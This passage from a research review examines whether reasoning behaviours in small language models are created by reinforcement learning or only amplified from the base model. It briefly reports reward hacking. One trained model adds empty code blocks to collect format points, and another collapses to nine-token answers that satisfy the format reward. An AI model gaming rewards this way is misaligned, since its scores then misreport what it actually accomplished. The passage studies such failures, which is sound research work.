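SFT can also make training more stable. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared base and fine-tuned models under a reward that treated the most common answer as correct. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a fine-tuned version improved for a while before collapsing. Qwen2.5-1.5B's rewards were almost entirely inaccurate by step 200, while those of a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces stayed more than 80% accurate. This kind of reward can reinforce a common wrong answer, so the results may not carry over to a reward that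 checks whether the answer is correct.

### The prompt used during training

Researchers usually put an instruction such as "think step by step" before every training problem. Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B five times with GRPO, changing only this instruction and its tags. Depending on the run, the model had to think, plan, write code, recall knowledge or list examples before answering. Half the reward was for a correct answer and half for using the right tags.

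A judge model then counted behaviours in the responses to 811 mathematics and science questions:

| Instruction during training | Verification | Backtracking | Subgoal setting | Responses with code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 195 | 30 | 1,707 | 193 |
| Think | 150 | 27 | 1,354 | 34 |
| Plan | 110 | 32 | 2,450 | 23 |
| Write code | 262 | 42 | 1,628 | 602 |
| Recall knowledge | 148 | 63 | 1,180 | 14 |
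| List examples | 98 | 46 | 1,545 | 21 |

The paper labels the subgoal-setting column "backward chaining". But the judge prompt printed under that name is about subgoals, and the one printed under "subgoal setting" is about working backwards from the target. If the researchers used the prompts as printed, the labels on the two sets of counts are swapped. That seems likely, since planning raised the "backward chaining" count most, and Zeng and colleagues had dropped backward chaining as unsuited to mathematics.

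The instruction affected how the models behaved. The coding model verified more than twice as often as the one told to list examples, and the planning model set the most subgoals. But an instruction doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. The model told to list examples gave fewer than the untrained model did. The coding model often solved a problem in words, then still earned the points for the tags by adding a code block containing only a comment that no code was necessary.

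It is harder to say how much of this the model learned. Taveekitworachai and colleagues tested each trained model with its training instruction still in place, so the instruction could have produced some of the behaviour. They also gave the instructions to the untrained model, which should help separate the effect of the instruction from that of training. But some of the untrained model's counts exceed 811, even for labels that a response can earn only once, so the comparison isn't reliable.

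The planning instruction failed in smaller or weaker models. Qwen2.5-3B learned to produce nine-token responses on the mathematics tests, just long enough to satisfy the format, and its score on 500 MATH problems fell from 49.4% to 0%. Once every response in a group earns half a point for its tags and none is correct, all the advantages are 0, so GRPO can't move the model out of this state.

Llama-3.1-8B's responses also collapsed, to an average of 24 tokens with the thinking instruction and 32 with the planning one, and the judge found no verification in either case. Yet the same base model started verifying more in Zeng and colleagues' run, which used a simpler prompt, easy problems and no format reward. So the behaviours a model gains can depend on the training setup as well as on the behaviours it starts with.

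### How much does size explain?

Within the Qwen2.5 family, size seems to affect where a model starts more than how much it improves. In Zeng and colleagues' runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained more accuracy than either the 0.5-billion or the 7-billion one, but the 7-billion model already showed all four behaviours often before training. The runs also differed in more than size, since the smallest model trained on easier problems and the two smallest used a simpler prompt. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that the larger the Qwen2.5 model, the lower its test loss after reinforcement learning, but it didn't measure behaviours.

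Size explains very little of the difference between model families. Mistral-7B-v0.1, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are nearly the same size but behaved in three different ways. Llama-3.1-70B showed less of every behaviour than Qwen2.5-3B.

The *Ring-Zero* experiments suggest that size plays a larger role, though they tested only very large models. Tang and colleagues applied zero RL to models with 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters under the same settings. The larger model reached 89% on the 2024 AIME after 3,600 steps, while the smaller one reached 72% after 5,200. The smaller model also needed a specially designed reward to develop structured formatting and self-verification, which the larger one developed without it.

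Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that scale makes such hand-designed rewards unnecessary. But models don't need a trillion parameters to start verifying without a special reward, since DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did so with a reward for correct answers alone. The studies may also have meant different things by verification. Tang and colleagues illustrate these behaviours with examples, while Zeng and colleagues counted them with a fairly lenient judge.

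### Do the behaviours have to be there at the start?

Gandhi and colleagues argue that a model can make good use of longer reasoning only if it has certain behaviours before reinforcement learning. This must be true in at least a weak sense, because training can't reinforce something the model never does. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) reports a similar limit for solving problems. Qwen3-8B rarely learned to handle types of physics problem that it had failed in all 64 attempts before training.

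The behaviours don't seem to need to be common before training. In Zeng and colleagues' results, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and the larger Mistral-Small-24B all made large gains from low starting rates.

The two studies may disagree partly because they sampled different amounts. If a base model backtracks in 1% of its traces, Gandhi and colleagues, who sampled four traces for each of 256 puzzles per step, would get about 10 traces with backtracking per step. Zeng and colleagues, who sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, would get about 82. Only successful traces help the behaviour spread, and a model that starts with low accuracy on Countdown won't produce many. A behaviour could therefore be too rare to spread in the 250 steps of Gandhi and colleagues' experiment but common enough to spread in Zeng and colleagues'.

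Zeng and colleagues found, again only in Mistral-Small-24B, that the number of answers sampled per problem matters. With one or four, training was unstable and sometimes collapsed. With 32, average accuracy after 100 steps was about 6 points higher than with eight. If a behaviour appears in 1% of answers, a group of four has a 4% chance of containing it at least once, compared with 8% for eight and 28% for 32.

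Sampling can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-7B-v0.1 had as many samples as Llama-3.1-8B and gained nothing. The behaviours may have been even rarer in Mistral's answers, or they may have appeared mostly in wrong ones. If a model checks its arithmetic badly, checking doesn't produce more correct answers, so the reward doesn't reinforce it. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by sampling many thousands of answers from the base model and comparing how often answers with and without each behaviour are correct.

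## Are the behaviours new, or already in the base model?

In February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek-R1-Zero appeared, Liu, Chen and colleagues at Sea AI Lab looked for self-reflection in base models, which had received no reinforcement learning (*There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, 2025). They gave several of these models 500 competition problems, drew 40,000 responses from each model, and searched the responses for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again", but not for "wait".

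The listed reflection phrases appeared in the Qwen2.5, Rho-Math and DeepSeek-Math models, most often in Qwen2.5. Llama-3.1-8B produced none, but the phrases may have been too rare to catch, or Llama may reflect in words that weren't on the list.

Much of the base models' reflection did not help. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of the reflective phrases occurred in responses with wrong answers. Liu and colleagues call reflection superficial when it changes a correct answer to a wrong one or repeats itself without reaching a correct one. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, with a small reward for correct formatting and a large one for a correct answer. For the first 88 steps, the model mainly learned to finish in time and format its answer. After that, it retried and earned the larger reward more often. They conclude that reinforcement learning turns superficial reflection into effective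 reflection, which would mean that the habit of reflecting comes from pretraining.

### Giving the base model more attempts

Even if a base model already shows reflection, training might still let it solve problems it couldn't solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving the base and trained models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The base model should catch up as k grows if training only makes correct answers more frequent, but the trained model should stay ahead if training adds a new ability.

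Drawing exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore draw a larger number n, count the correct ones (c), and calculate the chance that a random k of them would include at least one correct answer:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Suppose a base model answers a problem correctly in 2 of 16 attempts. Its pass@1 is 2/16, or 12.5%. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight of the 16 attempts, and 3,003 of them contain no correct answer, so pass@8 is 1 − 3,003/12,870, or about 77%. If training raises the number of correct attempts to 8 of 16, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@8 to almost 100%. The trained model's lead is therefore 37.5 points at one attempt but only 23 points at eight.

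Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual problems, and the base models usually ended up ahead. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and kept 821 others for testing:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
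| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 steps, pass@1 on the held-out problems more than doubled, while pass@256 fell by less than a point. By step 450, pass@256 had fallen by 5.2 points in total, or about 43 problems. After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the held-out ones, so some of the loss in pass@256 may come from training too long on the same problems.

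The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models never solved. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The version trained by Zeng and colleagues solved 19 of those 23 and no others. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces kept a much higher pass@k than its base model as k grew. So pass@k can detect a new ability when a model acquires one from a stronger teacher.

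Zeng and colleagues had reached a more optimistic conclusion from Mistral-Small-24B, which is larger than the models this report counts as small. They found a wide gap in pass@k between the base and trained versions, and took this as evidence that reinforcement learning does more than reorder answers the base model already gives. Yue and colleagues tested other models from the same project but not this one, so both results can be right. Mistral-Small-24B also started with almost no verification or backtracking, so it may have had more room to improve.

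### What pass@k can show about behaviours

When k is large, a model can score well by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would solve about 23% of problems within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. Yue and colleagues removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems as too easy to guess and saw the same trend in the remaining 18. They also read the traces behind correct answers to the hardest of these. The base model produced at least one sound trace for five of six problems (they set aside a seventh as ambiguous), and the trained model did for four of six.

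One of the base-model traces printed as correct contains two arithmetic errors that cancel out. Qwen2.5-7B has to work out how many of a town's 900 residents own all four listed items. It gets a negative number, writes that this is impossible, tries again, reaches another contradiction and writes that it will try a different approach. This is clearly backtracking, and it leads to the correct answer, 73. But the last calculation gives the sum of 195, 367, 562 and 900 as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and it also subtracts 805 instead of 905.

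Pass@k counts solved problems regardless of how the model solved them. A base model might solve a problem once in 256 attempts by direct calculation, without checking its work. Training might teach the model to check its work, but if it does so only on problems the base model could already solve occasionally, pass@256 wouldn't change. To link pass@k results to behaviours, researchers would have to count the behaviours in the base model's rare correct answers.

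Yue and colleagues measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's responses. These responses had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of its own most probable responses. This suggests that the base model could have written them, but the test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 responses from each model.

### Borrowing words from the trained model

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied this question by changing the base model's output during generation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with zero RL, using GRPO, then tested the base and trained models on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts per problem. Average accuracy rose from 10.00% to 19.32%.

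The trained model's responses were easy to recognise. They nearly always opened with "Alright, I have this problem" and used "Wait" about 5.7 times on average, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. They were also twice as long as the base model's, so the rate of "Wait" per token rose about tenfold.

The base model wrote "Wait" about 40 times as often as it did in Kou and colleagues' study, probably because the problems and prompts differed. A behaviour can therefore look almost absent from a base model in one study and just uncommon in another.

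Zhang, Lu and colleagues first tested whether training just "sharpens" the base model, making its most likely responses even more likely. They used power sampling, which draws responses in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This recovered only 18% of the gain from training on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and brought no consistent improvement on the AIME.

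They then generate text with the base model, using the trained model for some of the tokens. At each step, both models rank the possible next tokens given the text so far. If their top tokens match, the base model samples the next token as usual. Otherwise, the trained model's top token comes next.

The table compares this hybrid with simpler changes to the base model. The share recovered is the increase in accuracy over the base model, divided by the 9.32-point gain from training.

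| How the answers were written | Accuracy | Share of the gain recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model alone | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, forced to start with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| The same opening, plus the base model's own top token wherever the models disagreed | 14.74% | 51% |
| Hybrid, using the trained model's top token wherever they disagreed | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Trained model alone | 19.32% | 100% |

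The models disagreed at about 4% of positions. In an average response of about 6,200 tokens, that is roughly 250 borrowed tokens, which is more than the phrase "a few decisions" in the paper's subtitle suggests. Each borrowed token also affects everything the base model writes afterwards. For example, the hybrid's responses were nearly as long as the trained model's.

Forcing the base model to begin its answer with "Alright" raised its score by 3 points. The word contains no mathematics, so the gain must come from something the base model could already do. The effect is fragile, though. Forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.61%, and the base model's own score ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs.

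Most of the later borrowed tokens aren't obvious signs of reflection either. Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined 38 correct hybrid responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.1% were opening or pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait".

A single "Wait" can still change what the base model does. In one correct response, the trained model supplies "Wait" just after the text reaches a total of 809, and the base model itself then generates the check, a reminder to avoid double-counting.

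It is hard to write a rule for when to insert "Wait". When the researchers forced it whenever the base model started a new section straight after a formula, accuracy fell to 4.48%. Forcing it whenever it was among the five most likely tokens gave an accuracy of 6.25%, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. The trained model uses "Wait" almost that often without a similar loss of accuracy. Both rules were crude, and a learned rule might do better.

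With more attempts, the base model caught up with the trained one, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The hybrid stayed ahead of both:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.26% | 19.77% | 18.98% |
| 16 | 31.02% | 39.41% | 41.69% |
| 256 | 61.64% | 61.40% | 67.50% |

These figures come from a separate run with more samples, so the first row differs slightly from the earlier results. At 256 attempts, the hybrid led the trained model by 6.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0. It led the base model by 5.9 points, but that interval just includes zero. Using the trained model for 92% of whole responses and the base model for the rest gave only 61.45%, so the advantage comes from combining the models within a response. The hybrid also needs more compute per attempt, because both models run at every step.

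The trained model's choices may therefore still be useful on harder problems, despite its lack of progress at 256 attempts. Zhang, Lu and colleagues suggest that training improved some choices but made the responses less varied. The trained model produced 3.2 distinct openings per 16 responses, compared with 15.6 for the base model and 9.7 for the hybrid. They don't claim that training created reasoning the base model could never produce, and a test of 256 attempts couldn't establish that.

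### Choosing between known strategies

Nobody outside Qwen knows exactly what data Qwen3-4B-Base was pretrained on. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a task and teaching the model the relevant skills themselves. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using arithmetic on 11 numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. It replaced the numbers with made-up symbols so that the model couldn't rely on ordinary arithmetic alone.

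Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations to carry out. Others gave the operations and the result, and asked for the starting number. For instance, adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3, modulo 11. Solving forward means writing x + 3 + 1 = 3 and solving for x. Solving backward means starting from the result and undoing each step. Subtracting 1 from 3 gives 2, and subtracting 3 from 2 gives −1, which is 10 modulo 11.

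The researchers used SFT to teach the model forward solutions, backward solutions or a random mixture of both, on problems with two to five steps. They then applied GRPO to problems with six to nine steps:

| Strategies taught | Accuracy on 6–9 steps before GRPO | After GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

Within about 40 steps of training, the model that knew both strategies learned to use forward solutions when the starting number was known and backward ones when it was unknown. The other models became more reliable, if at all, only on the kind of problem that suited their one strategy. None of them developed the strategy it hadn't seen, probably because twenty passes over examples of a single strategy had left almost no chance of sampling another.

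The mix of training problems also determined which strategy became common. When 90% of the problems gave the starting number, forward solutions rose to about 90% of the traces. A rise in enumeration during mathematical training could likewise happen because the training problems suit enumeration, even if the model has not become any better at it.

Training on problems no harder than the SFT examples didn't improve the strategies themselves. It raised the two-strategy model's score on the longer problems to only 60.0%, apparently by improving its choice of strategy, and slightly lowered the other two models' scores.

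### Combining known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to apply 25 functions that transform strings of letters and have uninformative names such as func_16. One function removes repeated letters, turning "aab" into "ab". Another puts marks around each letter, turning "ab" into "«a»«b»". Applying both in that order to "aab" gives "«a»«b»".

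After learning the functions one at a time, the model trained with GRPO on problems that combined two of them. The researchers tested it on combinations of functions that hadn't appeared in this second stage:

- On three-function problems, accuracy rose from about 5% to 30%, and on four-function problems from 1% to 15%.
- Training with GRPO on single functions left accuracy near zero for three or more functions.
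- Rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own correct answers, never exceeded 2.6% on three-function problems, even though it used the same two-function problems as GRPO.

The pass@k results depended on difficulty. With one or two functions, the untrained model caught up when given more attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. But with five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no new skills because they used problems that the base models could already solve with enough attempts.

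The traces changed too. Before training on combinations, more than half the responses to three-function problems ignored the combination, for example by analysing only one function. Afterwards none did, and most failures came from applying an individual function incorrectly. The training also raised accuracy on three-number Countdown puzzles from about 17% to 35% without any reinforcement learning on that game, but only if the model had already learned Countdown's basic skills.

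Whether combining functions was a new skill depends on the definition. Yuan and colleagues count a strategy as new if it combines existing skills to solve problems the model couldn't solve before. But the model already solved about 5% of the three-function problems before this training, so it could sometimes combine functions. Its pretraining data probably also included many nested functions in ordinary code.

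Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a different result when they chained their arithmetic problems together. GRPO improved accuracy on chains of three to five parts if the SFT examples included two-part chains. If they didn't, GRPO brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. They note the tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

The difficulty of the training problems may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues started with two functions, which their model sometimes handled correctly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with three or more parts, which their model may never have got right. Running GRPO on two-part chains first would test this. The models also differed in size (8 billion and 1.5 billion parameters), but size alone is unlikely to explain the difference. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), Llama-3.2-1B scored 36.93% on a test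 of combined skills after learning the separate skills and then training with reinforcement learning, compared with 10.46% after direct SFT on combined problems.

Other studies also disagree about whether models that practise skills separately learn to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills usually failed when a problem needed two of them together. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B-Instruct did learn to combine six separately trained skills for writing simulations of bouncing objects. In both studies, models almost never solved problems that required a qualitatively different approach.

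### Controlling what the model reads in pretraining

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled all of their models' training data. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems, each needing two to ten operations. A program checked every step as well as the answer, so correct answers reached through wrong steps didn't count.

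The researchers then applied GRPO to problems of different lengths. On problems with two to ten operations, training raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, the result depended on the training set. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 both at that length and at 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. The largest gain was 42 points. The researchers call the range from 11 to 14 operations the model's "edge of competence", where problems are hard but not out of reach.

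This would explain much of the disagreement between Yue and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues. Ordinary mathematics problems resemble text that Qwen models have already been trained on in large quantities, while long chains of invented functions do not. But the explanation rests on an analogy, since a 100-million-parameter model trained only on arithmetic problems is very unlike Qwen2.5-7B.

A further experiment varied how much of the base model's pretraining data came from a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. All the pretraining problems from this setting had two operations. When they made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, the model did not learn to solve longer problems there through GRPO. When they made up 1%, or about 100 million of 10 billion tokens, it did, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

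Neither study measured verification or backtracking. The new abilities they found were longer combinations of operations that the models already knew.

### Random rewards and leaked test problems

If training mostly brings out what a base model already has, the reward might not need to be accurate. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. Rewarding wrong answers also produced large gains. Other models, such as OLMo2-7B, improved substantially only with correct rewards.

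Random rewards should push each token's probability up as often as down. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains from training on them to clipping, which limits how far one GRPO update can move a token's probability. Suppose the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability. A token that starts at 0.9 can fall to the lower limit of 0.72 but can't reach the upper limit of 1.08, because no probability exceeds 1. Clipping therefore limits only the decreases, so on balance the token becomes more likely. This can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

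Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write Python code as part of its reasoning. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of responses containing code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards, and accuracy rose with it. Code happened to correlate with correct answers in this model, so the same training would not improve a model whose most common habit was less useful.

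*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) replies that test problems had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. If the model has already seen MATH-500, training might help it recall answers, even with uninformative rewards. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which couldn't have leaked, only correct rewards led to steady improvement.

Leakage probably isn't the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also studied random rewards, using training data that its authors believe Qwen2.5-Math had not seen. It links clipping to changes in how varied the model's output is. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) instead argues for leakage, and identifies layers of the network that seem to trigger memorised answers. But it treats every question that went from wrong to right during training as leaked, so it assumes much of the leakage it needs to demonstrate.

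Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a simpler objection, that several studies underestimated how well their untrained models perform. Random rewards raised Shao and colleagues' model from 49.4% to about 71%. But Liu and colleagues had already got 69.0% from the same untrained model on the same kind of test by removing the prompt template. Nearly all the gain from random rewards could therefore come from compensating for a poor prompt.

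Leaked problems also affect the pass@k debate. A base model that has partly memorised an answer will probably produce it at least once in 256 attempts, which makes the base model look more capable and leaves less room for training to improve the score. Yuan and colleagues chose Llama and invented their functions partly to avoid this.

### Which meaning of "emergent" each result disputes

The researchers in this dispute often disagree about different things. The table sorts their results by the three meanings of "emergent".

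| Meaning of "emergent" | Evidence against | Evidence for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The base model never did it | Liu and colleagues found self-reflection before training. Yue and colleagues found few newly solvable problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found no new strategies. | Yuan and colleagues and Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that models could solve much longer combinations of known operations. |
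| It was rare, and training made it common | Little, except where the behaviour was already common, as in Qwen2.5-7B | Zhang, Lu and colleagues found far more use of "Wait", and evidence that its timing matters. |
| Nobody rewarded it directly | Format rewards and other extra rewards in some studies | Shao and colleagues found large changes even when the reward was random. |

Writing code became more common under random rewards, which had no connection with correct answers, so the increase can't show that training selected code because it worked. An unrewarded behaviour that becomes more common is therefore not necessarily a useful discovery by the model. Ideally, a study that finds more verification after training should include a run with random rewards, to see how much of the increase happens anyway.

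For verification and backtracking, the evidence strongly suggests that training makes existing behaviours more common and better timed, at least in the Qwen models. The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, where Liu and colleagues found no self-reflection phrases. Zhang, Neubig and Yue's method could directly test whether training can also create behaviours that the base model lacks. Researchers could pretrain small models on text in which 0%, 0.1% or 1% of the worked solutions contain a check, apply the same reinforcement learning to each, and see whether the 0% model ever starts checking its work.

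## Do the behaviours make answers more accurate?

Accuracy rose in all seven of Zeng and colleagues' small models, and verification also rose in several, but that doesn't mean verification made the answers more accurate. Mistral-7B-v0.1 improved without it. Models also often backtrack because their first approach has failed, so even useful backtracking could appear mostly in wrong answers.

Comparing traces that do and don't contain a behaviour can show that the behaviour correlates with accuracy, but not that it makes answers more accurate. Researchers learn more by changing the trace, for example by cutting it short or asking the model to reconsider, and seeing whether the answer changes. They can also change the training so that two models differ mainly in the behaviour, as Gandhi and colleagues did when they primed Llama.

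### A million traces searched for changes of approach

The largest comparison of traces is in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). They looked for mid-course shifts, where a trace switches from one approach to another. They used GRPO to train instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the smallest model in separate runs on mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle where the player slides vehicles around a grid to free one car. They trained the two larger models only on mathematics.

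Every 50 steps, each model answered a fixed set of test problems eight times at each of four sampling temperatures. This produced 723,200 traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 320,000 from the other two.

They also turned the "aha moment" into something countable. A checkpoint has one on a particular problem if it meets three conditions:

1. Earlier checkpoints almost always failed the problem.
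2. Earlier checkpoints almost never changed approach on it.
3. At this checkpoint, the traces that change approach are right more often than the model's traces on that problem overall.

With eight samples and the default thresholds, the first two conditions allow no correct answers and no shifts at any earlier checkpoint. The third requires a gain of more than 12.5 percentage points. Suppose three of the eight traces at step 500 are correct, and two of those three contain a shift while none of the wrong ones do. Accuracy is then 100% among traces with a shift and 37.5% overall, a gain of 62.5 points, so this would count if it also passed a test for statistical noise.

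Such moments were very rare. Even with looser thresholds, only 92 of 16,000 pairs of mathematics problem and checkpoint qualified at the highest temperature. But the definition requires both the shift and the success to be new, so a model that already changed approach usefully before training would never qualify. The figures for all shifts are therefore better evidence of whether shifts help.

### Why the raw gap misleads

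Across all three tasks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces were right 2.57% of the time with a shift and 16.44% without one. This looks like strong evidence that shifts do harm, but most of the gap comes from the mix of tasks:

| Task | Traces | Share with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crosswords | 83,200 | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics | 320,000 | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
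| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.3% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

Rush Hour accounts for about 83% of the traces with shifts but only 41% of the others, and the model almost never solves it, with or without a shift. If traces with shifts had been as accurate as other traces on the same task, they would still have scored only about 5.2% overall. Roughly four-fifths of the accuracy gap therefore comes from which tasks the shifts occurred in.

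The same issue arises within mathematics, because a hard problem makes both a shift and a wrong answer more likely. To address this, D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro fitted a regression that adjusts for temperature and includes a separate term for each problem, so that it in effect compares traces on the same problem.

| Model and task | Raw difference with a shift | Difference after controlling for the problem |
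| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | −18.35 points | −8.31 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | −37.85 points | −8.33 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | −17.56 points | −5.29 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | +10.54 points | +3.26 points (could be chance) |

More than half of each mathematics gap disappears, and the rest is still only a correlation. If one of two traces for the same problem has an error in its second line and the other has no errors, the first is more likely to reach a contradiction, change approach and end up wrong. Changing approach might have raised its chance of success from 5% to 15% and would still look harmful when the two traces are compared.

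### Limits of the shift study

The training in this study didn't change the models much. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 31% to 35% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 61.6% to 66.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 40.2% to 48.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On Rush Hour, the smallest model's accuracy stayed at about zero. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts don't become more frequent or more helpful with training, but runs with larger gains might have given a different result.

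The mathematics prompt also capped responses at 750 tokens, whereas DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses averaged more than 1,200 by the end of Zeng and colleagues' run. A model that abandons its approach after 500 tokens has only 250 left for the new one, so some traces with shifts may have failed because they ran out of tokens.

The detector was deliberately conservative. It counted a shift only if the trace contained a listed phrase, such as "wait" or "scratch that", and GPT-4o then judged that the plan had really changed. Doubtful cases counted as no shift, and GPT-4o's prompt included the line "Be conservative; these events are rare." A check that confirmed an answer didn't count as a shift, so the results concern changes of approach and provide little evidence about verification. Human raters also found shifts difficult to label. On 20 traces, the average kappa between pairs of raters was only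 0.42, although GPT-4o reached 0.79 against their majority vote.

For comparison, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran the same detector on DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. They report R1's shift rate on the 500 mathematics problems as 0.00–0.25% in the main text but 4.70–5.17% in the detailed results. The higher range matches the average they report elsewhere, so the lower one is probably a mistake. A more serious problem is that R1's traces without shifts were right only 53–56% of the time, while DeepSeek reported 97.3% accuracy on the same test. The setup may have cut off long traces or rejected correct answers over their format, so neither range is a good guide to how often R1 normally shifts.

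### Asking for a second attempt

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tried an intervention. After the model had answered, they queried it again with an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." For Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Their counts of changed answers also show how often reconsidering went wrong:

| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
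| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

The smallest model was as likely to make a right answer wrong as to correct a wrong one. Its accuracy rose because it started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Llama made right answers wrong so often that its accuracy fell.

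The second attempt needs another full response, which roughly doubles the computation. The study didn't test other ways to use that computation, such as taking the most common answer from several ordinary samples. The cue also includes a request to think step by step, which is known to help models even when they have no earlier answer to reconsider. A control with only that request would show how much the "wait" contributed.

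The cue helped more when the model had been uncertain on its first attempt, which suggests saving the second attempt for those cases. Timing also matters, since crude rules for inserting "Wait" partway through a response lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy.

### Common behaviours that say little about correctness

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, examined whether the behaviours that reasoning models show most are the ones associated with correct answers. They compared "thinking" models, trained to write long reasoning traces, with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. The 15 models had 3 to 9 billion parameters, and seven could also process images. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of other reasoning training.

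GPT-4o marked nine behaviours as present or absent in 15,282 traces. For each behaviour b, Nyandwi and colleagues then calculated what they call its lift:

$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ present}) - P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ absent})$$

Lift has the same weakness as the raw gap in the shift study. As a check, eight traces were sampled from Qwen3-4B for each of 250 mathematics problems, and traces for the same problem were compared. The table shows this comparison for the thinking version of the model.

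| Behaviour | Share of responses, thinking models | Share of responses, ordinary models | Lift, text-only models | Difference on the same problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-correction | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 points | +26.7 points |
| Hypothesis testing | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 point | +4.8 points |
| Acknowledging uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 points | +0.6 points |
| Confidence that fits the reasoning | Similar to ordinary models | Similar to thinking models | +79.6 points | +30.5 points |

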